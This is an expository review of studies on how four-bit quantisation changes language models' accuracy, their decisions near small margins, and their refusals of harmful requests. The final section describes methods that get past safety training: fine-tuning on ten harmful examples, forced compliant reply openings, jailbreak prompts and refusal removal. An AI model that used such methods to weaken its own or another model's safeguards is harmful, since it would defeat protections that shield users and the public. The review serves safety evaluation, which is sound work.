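Kurtić and colleagues tested four-bit copies of the DeepSeek-R1-Distill reasoning models, which are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1 model. They ran every question 20 times because the results vary a lot between runs. Over two mathematics tests and GPQA-Diamond, the four-bit copy of the model with 1.5 billion weights kept 93.5% of the original's accuracy, and copies of the five larger models kept between 97.2% and 99.5%.

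Liu and colleagues found similarly small losses with four-bit weights, mostly one to two points. With three-bit weights, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 11 points with GPTQ and 17 with AWQ. Accuracy fell more on harder problems. The 32-billion-parameter model, with its weights, activations and cache all stored in four bits, lost 4.2 points on AIME problems, 1.4 on an easier competition set and none on school mathematics. Lee and colleagues did not find that accuracy always fell most on hard tasks, but their tests required much shorter answers.

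Errors can build up over a long output because each new token depends on those before it. The quantised model computes the keys and values in its attention cache with rounded weights, so they are all slightly off. If it picks a token that the original model would not have picked, it also has to continue from a different text. Suppose each token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making the answer irrecoverably wrong. The risk is then about 0.5% over 500 tokens and about 18% over 20,000 (1 − 0.99999^20,000).

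In practice, errors don't accumulate so simply. Most changed tokens do no harm because the same step can be worded in many ways, and a reasoning model can correct its own mistakes. To find where rounding matters, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, gave a 16-bit model and its three-bit copy the same text and compared their probabilities for the next token. The probabilities differed most where the 16-bit model was already uncertain, often at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which start a new line of reasoning. They hardly differed at mathematical symbols.

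The three-bit copy tended to start its reasoning over too often. Quantising the 1.5-billion-parameter model to three bits with AWQ reduced its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 85.6% to 47.0% and increased its average reasoning length from 5,200 tokens to 23,400. In 139 of its 265 failures, the copy had found the right answer and then abandoned it, compared with 19 times for the original. Making the hesitation words less probable removed up to 58% of these errors without retraining.

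Both Lotfi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues found that models with four-bit weights reasoned at about the same length as their originals. But Liu and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped quantised models less than it helped 16-bit ones, and they suspect that accumulated error is the cause.

### Long documents

In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and on writing biographies and stories. Across all tasks, the four-bit copies lost an average of 1.8 points with AWQ, 2.7 with GPTQ and 6.9 with NF4. Eight-bit copies lost less than one point.

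The largest losses came in tests where the model has to find facts hidden in a long text. The losses grew as the text got longer, and at 128,000 tokens four-bit copies made with the worst method lost an average of 23 points. In NF4, the default four-bit format in Hugging Face's software library, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points on one such test while Qwen 2.5 72B gained 0.6, so size alone does not protect a model from these losses.

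Kurtić and colleagues found losses of only one to two points on RULER, a test of the same kind. Mekala and colleagues point out that this score is an average over many tasks and text lengths, starting at 4,000 tokens, so good results on short texts may hide poor ones on long texts. The methods also differ, since Kurtić and colleagues used carefully tuned GPTQ and did not test NF4. Mekala and colleagues suggest that rounding errors accumulate in the part of the model that tracks each token's position, but they did not test this.

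### Languages other than English

Kurtić and colleagues did not test languages other than English, but Mekala and colleagues repeated the search for hidden facts in 26 languages. Four-bit copies lost 2.1 to 4.6 points in English. NF4 copies lost 14 points in other widely used languages and 8.4 points in languages with little text online, such as Swahili and Tamil, where AWQ copies lost 4.7 points.

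Languages that don't use the Latin alphabet often suffer more. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024) found this pattern in a four-bit copy of Command, a model with 35 billion weights, and the largest gap was in mathematics problems. At three bits the difference becomes extreme. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) reports how much the perplexity of Qwen2.5-3B grew:

| Language | Perplexity, as a multiple of the original's |
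|---|---|
| English | 1.35 |
| Japanese | 3.04 |
| Korean | 3.49 |
| Arabic | 4.37 |

French and Spanish did only a little worse than English. A language-specific correction recovered 70% to 83% of the loss in Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and Korean, which means that much of the loss is systematic enough to repair.

Newer small models have the same weakness. Soualhi (2026), in *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, tested four-bit Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models in eight languages. The models no longer produced usable answers in some languages with little training text or a non-Latin script, and the languages that failed differed between the two families. Script alone doesn't explain the damage, because in Mekala and colleagues' tests GPTQ did slightly more harm in languages with non-Latin scripts, while NF4 did more harm in those with Latin scripts.

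### Tools and agents

Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* that four-bit quantisation reduced scores by 1% to 3% on planning workflows and calling tools, but by 10% to 15% on simulated applications such as science experiments and games. The application tests used 20 to 90 environments per benchmark and models with at most eight billion weights, so these losses may not apply to larger models.

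When a model can retry after a mistake, its final score can hide the damage done by quantisation. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, had agents solve simulated customer-service problems, with 456 conversations per test. Gemma-4-31B solved 66.7% of the telecom cases at 16 bits and 65.4% at four bits, a negligible difference. But the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. Nearly all of these were mistakes that the 16-bit model also made, but less often.

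The score barely moved because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation. When Jang and colleagues counted only the conversations that succeeded with two failures or fewer, the gap between the original and the four-bit copy grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. An agent that sends payments or deletes files may not be allowed that many failures. Most of the other models did not have this problem. Qwen-3.6-27B, for example, named a missing tool in 0.4% of its calls at 16 bits and 0.5% at four. Jang and colleagues conclude that four-bit quantisation is mainly a risk for agents that already make a particular mistake often, although another Gemma 4 model that also often named missing tools got only slightly worse.

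Coding agents can also compensate for errors by running their programs and fixing them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) tested four coding models with 7 to 32 billion weights on 115 competition problems and found no statistically significant loss at four bits. The largest model's score fell by more than a fifth, from 13.9% to 10.7% with AWQ and 11.0% with GPTQ, but with so few problems solved, a real loss of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

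Results on recovering from a failed tool call are even less certain. In *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026), the eight-bit copy of Qwen did anywhere from 50 points worse to 35 points better than the four-bit copy, depending on the wording of the prompt.

### Models trained on more text

Developers often train small models on far more text than their size seems to call for, because this makes them better without making them larger. It may also make them harder to round. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) fits the following formula to the loss that rounding adds:

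added loss = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

D is the number of training tokens, N the number of weights and P the number of bits, and the other letters are positive constants. The added loss grows with the amount of training text and shrinks with the number of weights or bits. If a small model trains for long enough, further training can make its quantised copy worse while the original still improves. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) finds that the added loss in the Pythia models grows with D to the power 0.53, so doubling the training text raises the added loss by about 45%.

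*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) disputes that the amount of training text causes the damage from rounding. The damage rises sharply towards the end of training, when developers usually reduce the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights. In an experiment with a 160-million-weight model, runs that ended after different amounts of text, up to 100 billion tokens, had similar four-bit errors once the learning rate had come down. That model is tiny, but the result suggests that developers could reduce the damage by changing the training schedule.

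Tests of finished models give mixed evidence on whether training on more text makes a model lose more accuracy when quantised. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about seven times as much text as Llama 2 7B. On the easier academic set, Lee and colleagues found that the newer model lost more with AWQ (1.8 points against 1.3) but much less with GPTQ from the same tool (1.3 against 3.8).

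## Answers that change while the score does not

Suppose a model and its four-bit copy answer the same 1,000 questions. Only the model is right on 60 of them, and only the copy is right on 58. The copy's accuracy is just 0.2 percentage points lower, but 118 answers have switched between right and wrong. Each switch is called a flip. Benchmark scores and recovery show only the net shift, which is what remains after flips in opposite directions cancel, in this case a loss of two questions.

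In real quantised copies, gains and losses can cancel out just as closely. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) tested Clef, a 27-billion-weight Cloudflare model that picks one option from a fixed list, on 31,275 public questions. Quantising it to Q4_K_M changed 1,000 answers, of which 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right and 134 from one wrong answer to another. The quantised model got six fewer questions right, a drop in accuracy of 0.02 percentage points.

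### Why the flips nearly cancel

*Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (2022) described an image-recognition network and its compressed copy that had exactly the same accuracy but gave different answers on 216 test items. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) were the first to show this effect clearly in language models, in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They tested six quantisation schemes on Llama 2 and Yi chat models. Over seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within 2% of the original's, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped. They counted only changes between right and wrong, and including changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the number of flips on MMLU by 43%.

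Random damage from quantisation corrects almost as many answers as it spoils. This seems odd because there are usually more right answers to lose, and a wrong answer has to change to the one right option to count as a gain. Dutta and colleagues explain that models are less sure of their wrong answers, so those change more often. With four-bit GPTQ, Llama 2 70B changed 3.7% of its right answers on MMLU and 9.5% of its wrong ones.

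At those rates, a model that gets 600 of 1,000 questions right loses 22 right answers and changes 38 of its wrong ones. If half of those 38 change to the right option, it gains 19 and the net loss is three questions. Half is more than the one in three expected by chance, but the right option is often the model's second choice.

Perplexity has the same weakness. It doesn't change if rounding makes some tokens more probable and others less probable by the same amount on the log scale. Dutta and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how much a copy's answers or probabilities differ from the original's, as well as how good they are.

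### Why close decisions flip first

A model that chooses between options gives each one a score and picks the highest. The margin m is the gap between the top two scores. Rounding error moves all the scores slightly, and the choice changes only if the movement is large enough to close the gap. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, treat the change in the margin as random noise with a bell-curve distribution:

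P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

Here σ is the typical size of the change, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Suppose the original scores option A at 2.0 and option B at 1.4, and σ is 0.5. The margin is 0.6, or 1.2 times σ, so the chance of a flip is Φ(−1.2), about 12%. Other margins give very different results:

| Margin | Original's probability for its choice (two options) | Chance of a flip |
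|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 42% |
| 0.6 | 65% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 73% | 2.3% |
| 2.0 | 88% | 0.003% |

Shewale and colleagues tested the formula on eight reward models, which score replies so that software can choose the better one. In every setting, at least 89% of the flips had a margin below 2σ. The formula overestimated the number of flips in all 30 settings, typically by 20% to 45%. For chat models acting as judges, it sometimes underestimated the number, at worst predicting 23.6% flips when 37.6% occurred.

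The margin also helps explain why small models flip more. As the Qwen3-based reward models grew from 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights, the share of decisions with a margin below 2σ fell from 24.9% to 7.0%, and the flip rate with NF4 on a standard benchmark fell from 6.8% to 1.2%. Clef gave its top option a probability below 0.7 on 17.7% of the questions, and those questions accounted for 89% of the Q4_K_M build's flips. Only four answers flipped on the 19,233 questions where that probability was at least 0.9.

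Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) propose in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* that rounding shrinks margins. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) gives the new margin as roughly c × m + b, where m is the original margin and c is usually below one. According to Blagojevich and Sunderland, this formula predicted flip rates across 16 models with a median error of 1.0 point. Shrinkage alone can't reverse a decision, since a positive margin multiplied by 0.8 is still positive, but noise can reverse a smaller margin more easily. In the worked case, shrinkage would reduce the margin to 0.48 and raise the chance of a flip from 12% to 17%.

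Not every model shows this shrinkage. When *Sirius-Tiamat* fitted the same line to a small classifier, four-bit rounding lowered the margins by a roughly constant 0.43 and added noise, with almost no shrinkage. Shewale and colleagues found shrinkage with plain four-bit rounding, but allowing for it improved their predictions in only 17 of 30 settings. The evidence that flips concentrate at small margins is much stronger than the evidence for any one formula for them. However, *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) found that in eight-bit image models, margins identified the flips only where the copy had kept its accuracy.

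*A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips under Post-Training Quantization* (Razan and Shivam, 2026) addresses the same problem. A first-order theory approximates the change in a margin by multiplying each weight's rounding error by the margin's sensitivity to that weight, then adding up the results. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) summarises Razan and Shivam's comparison of random weight noise with real four-bit error, based on the first token of each reply. The noise model predicted too few flips, and the refusals that broke were the ones that had been weakest in the original model.

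Quantisation also disturbs the model more on some texts than on others. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, compared 50 pairs of three- and four-bit methods on the same web texts. The errors of the two methods in each pair had an average correlation of 0.82, so switching methods may still leave large errors on many of the same texts.

### How one early token changes a reply

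A chat reply is a long series of such choices, one for each token. Suppose a user asks whether to repair or replace an old boiler, and the original opens with "Repair" at 41% against "Replace" at 39%. In the copy, "Replace" is more probable than "Repair". If the software always takes the most probable token, the copy opens with "Replace" and continues from there. The rest of the reply will probably give reasons for buying a new boiler, even if the copy's later probabilities are almost exactly what the original's would have been after the same opening.

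If each token has a 1% chance of differing, a 128-token reply has a 28% chance of being identical (0.99^128), and a 500-token reply has less than a 1% chance. A difference matters most when an early token determines what the reply will say, as with a yes or no.

Dutta and colleagues' results on longer answers fit this account. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, 12% to 30% of answers flipped, compared with 2% to 4% on short trivia questions. The trivia task was also easier, so answer length probably does not explain the whole difference.

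### Confidence, truthfulness and social bias

A well-calibrated model is right on, say, 80% of the questions where it is 80% confident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 2.5 points for Clef and 3.6 for the related nine-billion-weight model. None of their four-bit builds changed that gap by more than 0.3 points, and three of the four reduced it. However, the part of the model that scores the options stayed at 16 bits in those builds, so ordinary chat models may fare worse.

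Other work disagrees on whether low precision raises or lowers confidence. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites a study by Proskurina and colleagues in which four-bit GPTQ lowered the probability that models assigned to the right answer, especially when that probability was already low. *Precision-Induced Miscalibration* reports that low-precision arithmetic makes neural networks overconfident. Both can be true of the same model, since it can lose confidence in the right answer and still be too confident in the answer it picks.

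The best figures on truthfulness come from Lee and colleagues, who found TruthfulQA losses of at most 3.6 points. Grading errors can produce differences of that size. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) allows for the grader's accuracy to differ between the original model and its quantised copy. Suppose half of each model's answers are truthful, and the grader wrongly accepts 10% of the untruthful ones. If it recognises 90% of the original's truthful answers but only 84% of the copy's, perhaps because the copy words them differently, the measured rates are 50% and 47%, an apparent loss of 3 points even though both models are equally truthful.

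The largest study of social bias is *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* by Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026). They made 50 quantised versions of ten chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights and ran them on 13 datasets. Even where the overall bias score had not changed significantly, 13% to 14% of responses flipped on two multiple-choice tests and 21% in a set of conversations. A classifier labelled the conversations, so some of those flips may be labelling errors. After correction for the number of tests, 11.4% of the changes in overall scores were significant, and these were about equally split between increases and decreases.

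The flips fit the margin pattern: responses on which the model was very uncertain flipped 10% to 20% of the time, and confident ones mostly less than 2%. When Hua and colleagues trained a model to be less certain before quantising it, more of its responses flipped, which is evidence that uncertainty causes flips.

Studies of average bias mostly find small changes. The GPTQ and AWQ figures in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) don't support its conclusion that quantisation consistently makes models less fair. On CrowS-Pairs, a test of preference for stereotyped sentences, the English scores of three models with 7 to 8 billion weights moved between 0.7 points towards neutral and 1.6 points away from it. The one large drop was on a toxicity test, where the AWQ copy of Gemma 7B fell from 0.49 to 0.41, but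 the original was already scoring about what guessing would give (0.5).

Quantisation lowers accuracy more in small models than in large ones on BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotyped answers. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) found that four-bit rounding lowered accuracy by 4.5 points in Gemma 3 1B and by only 0.3 points in Gemma 3 12B. Neither model size nor quantisation method determined whether biased answers became more or less common.

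*QuantiBias* (2026) measured how often Qwen and Gemma models challenge, correct or decline a stereotype. From eight bits down to about four, that share changed by between −1.1 and +4.4 percentage points. The Qwen builds from eight bits to four changed their responses to 9% to 13% of one set of prompts, but rerunning the same model with random sampling would produce about as many changes. At 2.8 bits per weight and below, the share of stereotypes the models challenged, corrected or declined collapsed.

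### Testing for a real effect

A fair test gives both builds the same prompts and compares their answers item by item. Items that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in accuracy, so the exact McNemar test uses only the flips between right and wrong. If rounding favours neither direction, each flip is equally likely to be a loss (right to wrong) or a gain (wrong to right). With 60 losses and 58 gains, the chance of a split at least that uneven is about 93%, so there is no sign of a net shift. If the same 118 flips had split 80 to 38, the chance would be below 0.1%.

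Pairing makes the test more sensitive. With 118 flips in 1,000 questions, a split of 71 to 47, or a net shift of 2.4 points, is just significant at the usual 5% level. If the two builds had answered different sets of 1,000 questions and scored around 80%, the gap would have to be about 3.5 points to be significant. A non-significant result doesn't rule out a change in accuracy, though. The 60 to 58 split is compatible with anything from a loss of about 2.3 points to a gain of 1.9.

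Testing whether the quantised copy changes more answers than chance would requires a comparison for noise. A nearly lossless eight-bit build works well for this, and Kaya uses one to test refusals. Blagojevich and Sunderland also measured changes unrelated to rounding. The table shows how many of 2,400 decisions changed in Clef and in a smaller model from the same family.

| Comparison | 9 billion weights | 27 billion weights |
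|---|---|---|
| Restarting llama.cpp, both at 16 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Another program instead of llama.cpp, both at 16 bits | 6 | 16 |
| Q8_0 against 16 bits | 21 | 25 |
| Q4_K_M against 16 bits | 139 | 84 |
| Restarting vLLM, both in NVFP4 | 20 | 22 |
| NVFP4 against 16 bits | 139 | 136 |

Four-bit rounding changed roughly four to seven times as many decisions as the next largest source of changes, while the eight-bit build changed barely more than that source. Comparing a four-bit file in one program with the original in another mixes the effect of rounding with the effect of switching programs, and the two can add up on some questions and cancel on others. Blagojevich and Sunderland advise running both builds in the same program and repeating the quantised run after a restart.

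Studies that run many comparisons also need to correct for chance findings. Shewale and colleagues ran 66 McNemar tests, of which 41 were significant at the 5% level and 33 remained significant after correction.

### When flips matter without a net shift

Balanced flips matter little to someone who asks a four-bit copy a single question, because the answer is as likely to be right as the original's. If the two answers differ, the original probably had low confidence in its answer too. Where close agreement matters, a system can send the least certain decisions back to the 16-bit model. For the smaller model in Clef's family, rechecking 17% to 18% of the public questions this way gave 99.5% to 99.7% agreement.

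Consistency matters more when a model sorts loan applications or job candidates. If a firm replaces the original model with a four-bit copy, some applicants get a different decision for reasons unrelated to their case. The changes may also affect some groups more than others. Hua and colleagues found that bias increased by up to 18.6% for some social groups and decreased by up to 14.1% for others, while overall bias changed little.

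Quantisation sometimes changes the text of an answer but not its substance. Shewale and colleagues had a reward model choose the best of 64 solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. The model's four-bit copy chose a different solution on 50.3% of the problems, but the final answers differed on only 4.5%, which is the relevant figure for someone who needs just the final answer.

Harmful and helpful flips that cancel out on a benchmark may not do so on other inputs. When Shewale and colleagues tested reward models on wrong but persuasive solutions, plain four-bit rounding produced 146 harmful flips and 54 helpful ones across four small models. NF4 made a different model family harder to fool, with 13 harmful flips and 41 helpful ones. Flips are also more common on unfamiliar tasks. The classifier in *Sirius-Tiamat* changed 4.3% of its decisions on the kinds of question it was trained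 for and 21.4% on public benchmarks, where far more of its decisions were close.

An auditor therefore can't assume that the original model's result on each test item holds for a quantised copy. The copy may answer a dangerous prompt that the original declined, even if their overall refusal rates are the same. A stable score on one kind of test also doesn't rule out a net shift on another. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) lists nine quantised builds of small models whose text quality held steady or improved while their refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points.

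## Whether four-bit copies refuse the same requests

A model's refusal rate is the share of a given set of requests that it declines. Safety training aims for a high rate on harmful requests. Declining a harmless request is a mistake called over-refusal, as when a model won't explain how to kill a frozen program because of the word "kill". Many researchers instead report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The two rates may not add up to 100%, since a model can also reply with gibberish or something too vague to be useful.

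Developers usually measure refusal rates on the 16-bit original. Someone who then rounds the weights to four bits could weaken the safety training without intending to or noticing. Some researchers report that refusals fall sharply at four bits, some find little change, and some find copies that refuse more than their originals.

### Rounding combined with further training

Some of the most alarming figures come from *Q-resafe* (2025). Chen, Zhang and colleagues quantised Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct with four methods and tested the copies on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions. The attack success rate was 0.3% for the original Llama model and 9.2% for the original Gemma model. Every method raised the rate in both models, at eight bits and at four.

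Three of the methods, AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA, also train the model on example conversations. Chen and colleagues tried three training sets: ordinary conversations, ten non-toxic examples that teach the model to obey, and ten harmful requests with harmful answers. The table gives attack success rates for Llama after this training.

| Version of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Ordinary examples | Obedience examples | Harmful examples |
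|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | not reported | 68.2% | 50.0% |
| AQLM, four bits | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT, four bits | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA, four bits | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

The training caused most of the harm. Ten harmful examples were enough to raise the 16-bit model's rate from 0.3% to 50% without any rounding. The four-bit copies did worse still. Rounding may have contributed, but the methods also differ in how they train the model.

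There is no 16-bit comparison for the ordinary examples, but the eight-bit copies are almost as good a baseline. Their rates were 17.1%, 15.1% and 41.7%, so going from eight bits to four added less than two points with each method. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) also attributes the loss of safety to the training. Its experiments included training models on their own answers, which involves the same quantisation and adapters but teaches almost nothing new. Safety fell only slightly, much less than after training on new material.

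The experiments by Chen and colleagues show that a build's maker can undo most of the safety training with ten example conversations, and a label such as "4-bit" would not reveal it. Chen and colleagues call these conversations calibration data, but a model learns to imitate them, unlike the sample text that GPTQ, AWQ and importance matrices use. The experiments therefore don't show that harmful sample text would weaken refusals in an ordinary GPTQ or GGUF build.

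### The right baseline for AWQ

Chen and colleagues' AWQ copies had no such training, so they are the better test of rounding. The attack success rates of 42.4% for the four-bit Llama and 0.3% for the original are not directly comparable because they come from different tests. For AWQ, the researchers generated 49 replies to each request under different sampling settings, and GPT-4 selected the highest-scoring one. They varied the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable when raised, and the top-k and top-p settings, which restrict the choice to likelier tokens.

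Under such sampling, the 16-bit Llama also gives many harmful answers:

| Sampling setting | 16 bits | AWQ, eight bits | AWQ, four bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.95 | 29.8% | 35.5% | 37.1% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 25.8% | 29.2% | 30.3% |
| Top-k 500 | 26.1% | 35.9% | 38.2% |
| Top-k 200 | 18.2% | 34.1% | 35.0% |
| Top-p 0.95 | 22.5% | 33.7% | 35.5% |
| Top-p 0.7 | 25.1% | 39.1% | 42.4% |

In their text, Chen and colleagues describe a rise from 29.8% to 42.4%, but this compares the original at one setting with the four-bit copy at another. At matching settings, the copy's rate is 4.5 to 17.3 points higher. That is still a substantial loss of safety, though far smaller than the 42-point rise from the default baseline.

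The eight-bit column makes it doubtful that rounding caused all of the increase. Eight-bit steps are 17 times finer than four-bit ones, so rounding error should have raised the eight-bit copy's rate much less. Yet that rate rose by 3.4 to 15.9 points, nearly as much as the four-bit copy's. In Gemma the increases were almost identical, at 5.6 to 7.3 points for eight bits and 5.7 to 7.5 for four. Some other difference between the tests of the originals and the copies, perhaps in the software, could have contributed.

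### Large losses in AWQ and GPTQ builds

Kadadekar's study, which found nine builds that lost refusals while their text quality held, covers 51 combinations of model and format. It includes six models with 1 to 7 billion weights, GGUF files at up to seven levels of precision, and 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. Seven of those 11 are among the nine:

| Model | Change in refusal rate, AWQ | Change in refusal rate, GPTQ |
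|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −61.8 points | −68.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −22.7 points | −20.9 points |
| Mistral 7B | −15.9 points | −12.3 points |
| Phi-2 | not tested | −55.5 points |

In contrast, none of the six Q4_K_M builds changed its refusal rate by more than 2.7 points. This figure comes from a language model that judged each reply, whereas the losses in the table apparently come from searching replies for typical refusal phrases. For Mistral 7B in Q4_K_M, the two methods gave refusal rates 65 points apart. But refusal rates judged by the language model also changed by up to 56.8 points in AWQ builds and 51.4 in GPTQ builds, so phrase matching does not explain the largest losses.

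Kadadekar found that quality held, but measured it mainly by how closely the wording of a reply resembles a reference text. By that measure, the two Llama 3.2 1B builds improved by more than 8 points. They may well have been badly damaged in ways the measure can't detect, since Lee and colleagues' four-bit copies of the same model did far worse than the original at school mathematics.

A more serious problem is that Kadadekar ran the builds in different programs, using llama.cpp (through Ollama) for the GGUF files, AutoAWQ for the AWQ builds and AutoGPTQ for the GPTQ builds. The 51 combinations appear to be 40 GGUF files and 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds, with no separate 16-bit baseline for AWQ or GPTQ. If so, the refusal rates of the AWQ and GPTQ builds were compared with those of a GGUF file run in another program. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), which seems to describe the same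 project, dates the original safety run to 5 March 2026 and a later run on small models to 31 March.

Programs may also differ in whether they apply the chat template, the markers that show the model where the user's message ends and its own reply begins. Ollama normally adds them automatically, but with AutoAWQ or AutoGPTQ the tester's script must add them. Kadadekar does not report whether the script did. Without the markers, a chat model may treat a request as text to continue, and its safety training used conversations that included them. A missing template could therefore cause large losses in AWQ and GPTQ builds and none in GGUF files, which is roughly what Kadadekar found.

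The GGUF results avoid this problem because each file and its baseline ran in the same program. They show little change at four bits but more at lower precision, with judged refusals changing by up to 8.2 points at three bits and 16.4 at two. The losses in Kadadekar's list of dangerous builds are all multiples of 1/220, which suggests that each rate was measured on 220 prompts. If so, a change of 2.7 points is only six prompts, too few to distinguish from chance.

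Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 of the study's answers, and its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of them. The relabelling didn't change the category of any dangerous build. The losses are therefore unlikely to be due to one judge's errors, but relabelling the same replies can't show whether the tested model received its requests in the right format.

### Studies that find small or mixed changes

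Even when the effect is modest, the safest quantisation method for one model can be the least safe for another. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, tested this on 1,067 risky questions chosen to be harder than those in an earlier test. The table gives the share of replies that a language model judged safe. QUIK keeps some of the most important weights at higher precision, and QuIP# rotates the weights, then rounds them in small groups instead of one at a time.

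| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, four bits | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, four bits | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, four bits | 84.4% | 79.5% |

QUIK left Llama as safe as before but lowered Mistral's safety score by 8.4 points, the largest drop among the three methods. AWQ lowered Mistral's score by less than two points. The judge agreed with human labels 92% of the time. Five linguists also labelled replies from some of the Llama versions. They rated 7.4% of the original model's replies unsafe, compared with 7.8% for the four-bit QUIK copy and 13.5% for a two-bit QuIP# copy. Another 6.3% of the QuIP# copy's replies were gibberish or repetition.

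For comparison, Kharinaev and colleagues included a 16-bit Llama from which someone had deliberately removed the tendency to refuse. Only 63.3% of its replies were safe, a drop of 30 percentage points, compared with a drop of 8.6 for the worst four-bit copy.

That altered model is also a reason to be cautious about multiple-choice safety tests. On SafetyBench, which asks a model to pick the right answer to safety questions, it scored 73.9%, the same as the original. Al Hakim and colleagues found the opposite mismatch. Their GPTQ copy of Llama 3.1 8B lost 42 points on SafetyBench, but its attack success rate on a set of requests that models should decline rose by only 0.6 points. Knowing which answer is safe and declining a harmful request are different skills, and rounding can damage either without the other.

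Al Hakim and colleagues also made AWQ and GPTQ copies of Gemma 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On two sets of harmful requests in English, the copies' attack success rates ranged from 0.7 points below the original model's to 2.9 points above it. On a third, multilingual set, the share of safe replies to the English requests changed by between −4.6 and +0.7 points. Results were worse in Korean and Arabic, where the share fell in all three models with both methods, by 1.1 to 16.5 points. The largest fall was for Llama in Arabic with GPTQ. The researchers counted nonsense separately, and rounding often damages these languages more than English, so some of the lost safe replies may have been nonsense rather than harmful advice.

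Model size may explain some of the disagreement. *MOMAT* (2026) reports that quantisation raised attack success by 3.0 and 4.4 points on two tests of a model with 7 billion weights, but lowered it by 2.0 and 0.7 points in one with 13 billion. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) tested models on requests with small random changes to the text. Eight-bit copies stayed as safe as their originals, but four-bit copies tended to be less safe, by 10.5% for Llama 3. Size mattered more than precision in that study, where Qwen 2 with half a billion weights was 23.2% less safe than the version with 1.5 billion.

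In *Quantization breaks the format*, Park, Kim and Lee (2026) tested GGUF builds by writing the start of a compliant reply for the model to continue. According to Kaya, they found that failures at two bits were concentrated in the smallest models. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) varied precision and temperature together, which can show whether rounding is more harmful at high temperatures. Kaya cites their work as evidence that four-bit rounding may change little or make some models refuse more.

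*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) argues, by contrast, that compression systematically weakens refusals. It gives the example of a request that a 16-bit model declined and its NF4 copy answered in full. A single example is weak evidence, because versions with the same overall refusal rate also differ in which requests they refuse.

### Three small models and an eight-bit comparison

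Kaya designed a November 2026 study to distinguish such flips from a real shift. It covers the chat versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Each model's main four-bit build uses round-to-nearest quantisation with groups of 64 weights. Kaya ran this build, an eight-bit build and the original in the same program with the same chat template. Kaya wrote down the main tests before collecting their data.

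The software always chose the most probable token, so running the same weights twice gave identical text. The eight-bit builds predicted ordinary text about as well as the originals. Yet 65% to 93% of their replies were worded differently from the originals' replies, and on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts the judge gave a different verdict on whether the reply was harmful. These changes nearly cancelled out, leaving net shifts between −1.2 and +0.7 points, none distinguishable from zero. Four-bit rounding changed the verdict on 8.0% to 18.5% of prompts, but that alone doesn't show that a model became more or less safe.

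Kaya then looked for net shifts in two settings. In the forced start, the model received one of 562 harmful requests and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which it had to continue. This tests how easily a user can get past a refusal, since refusing depends heavily on the first few tokens. In the free start, the model wrote its own reply to one of 400 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around safety training.

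| Model | Four-bit shift in harmful continuations, forced start | Four-bit shift in compliance, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 points | −2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 points | −10.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 points | +3.8 points |

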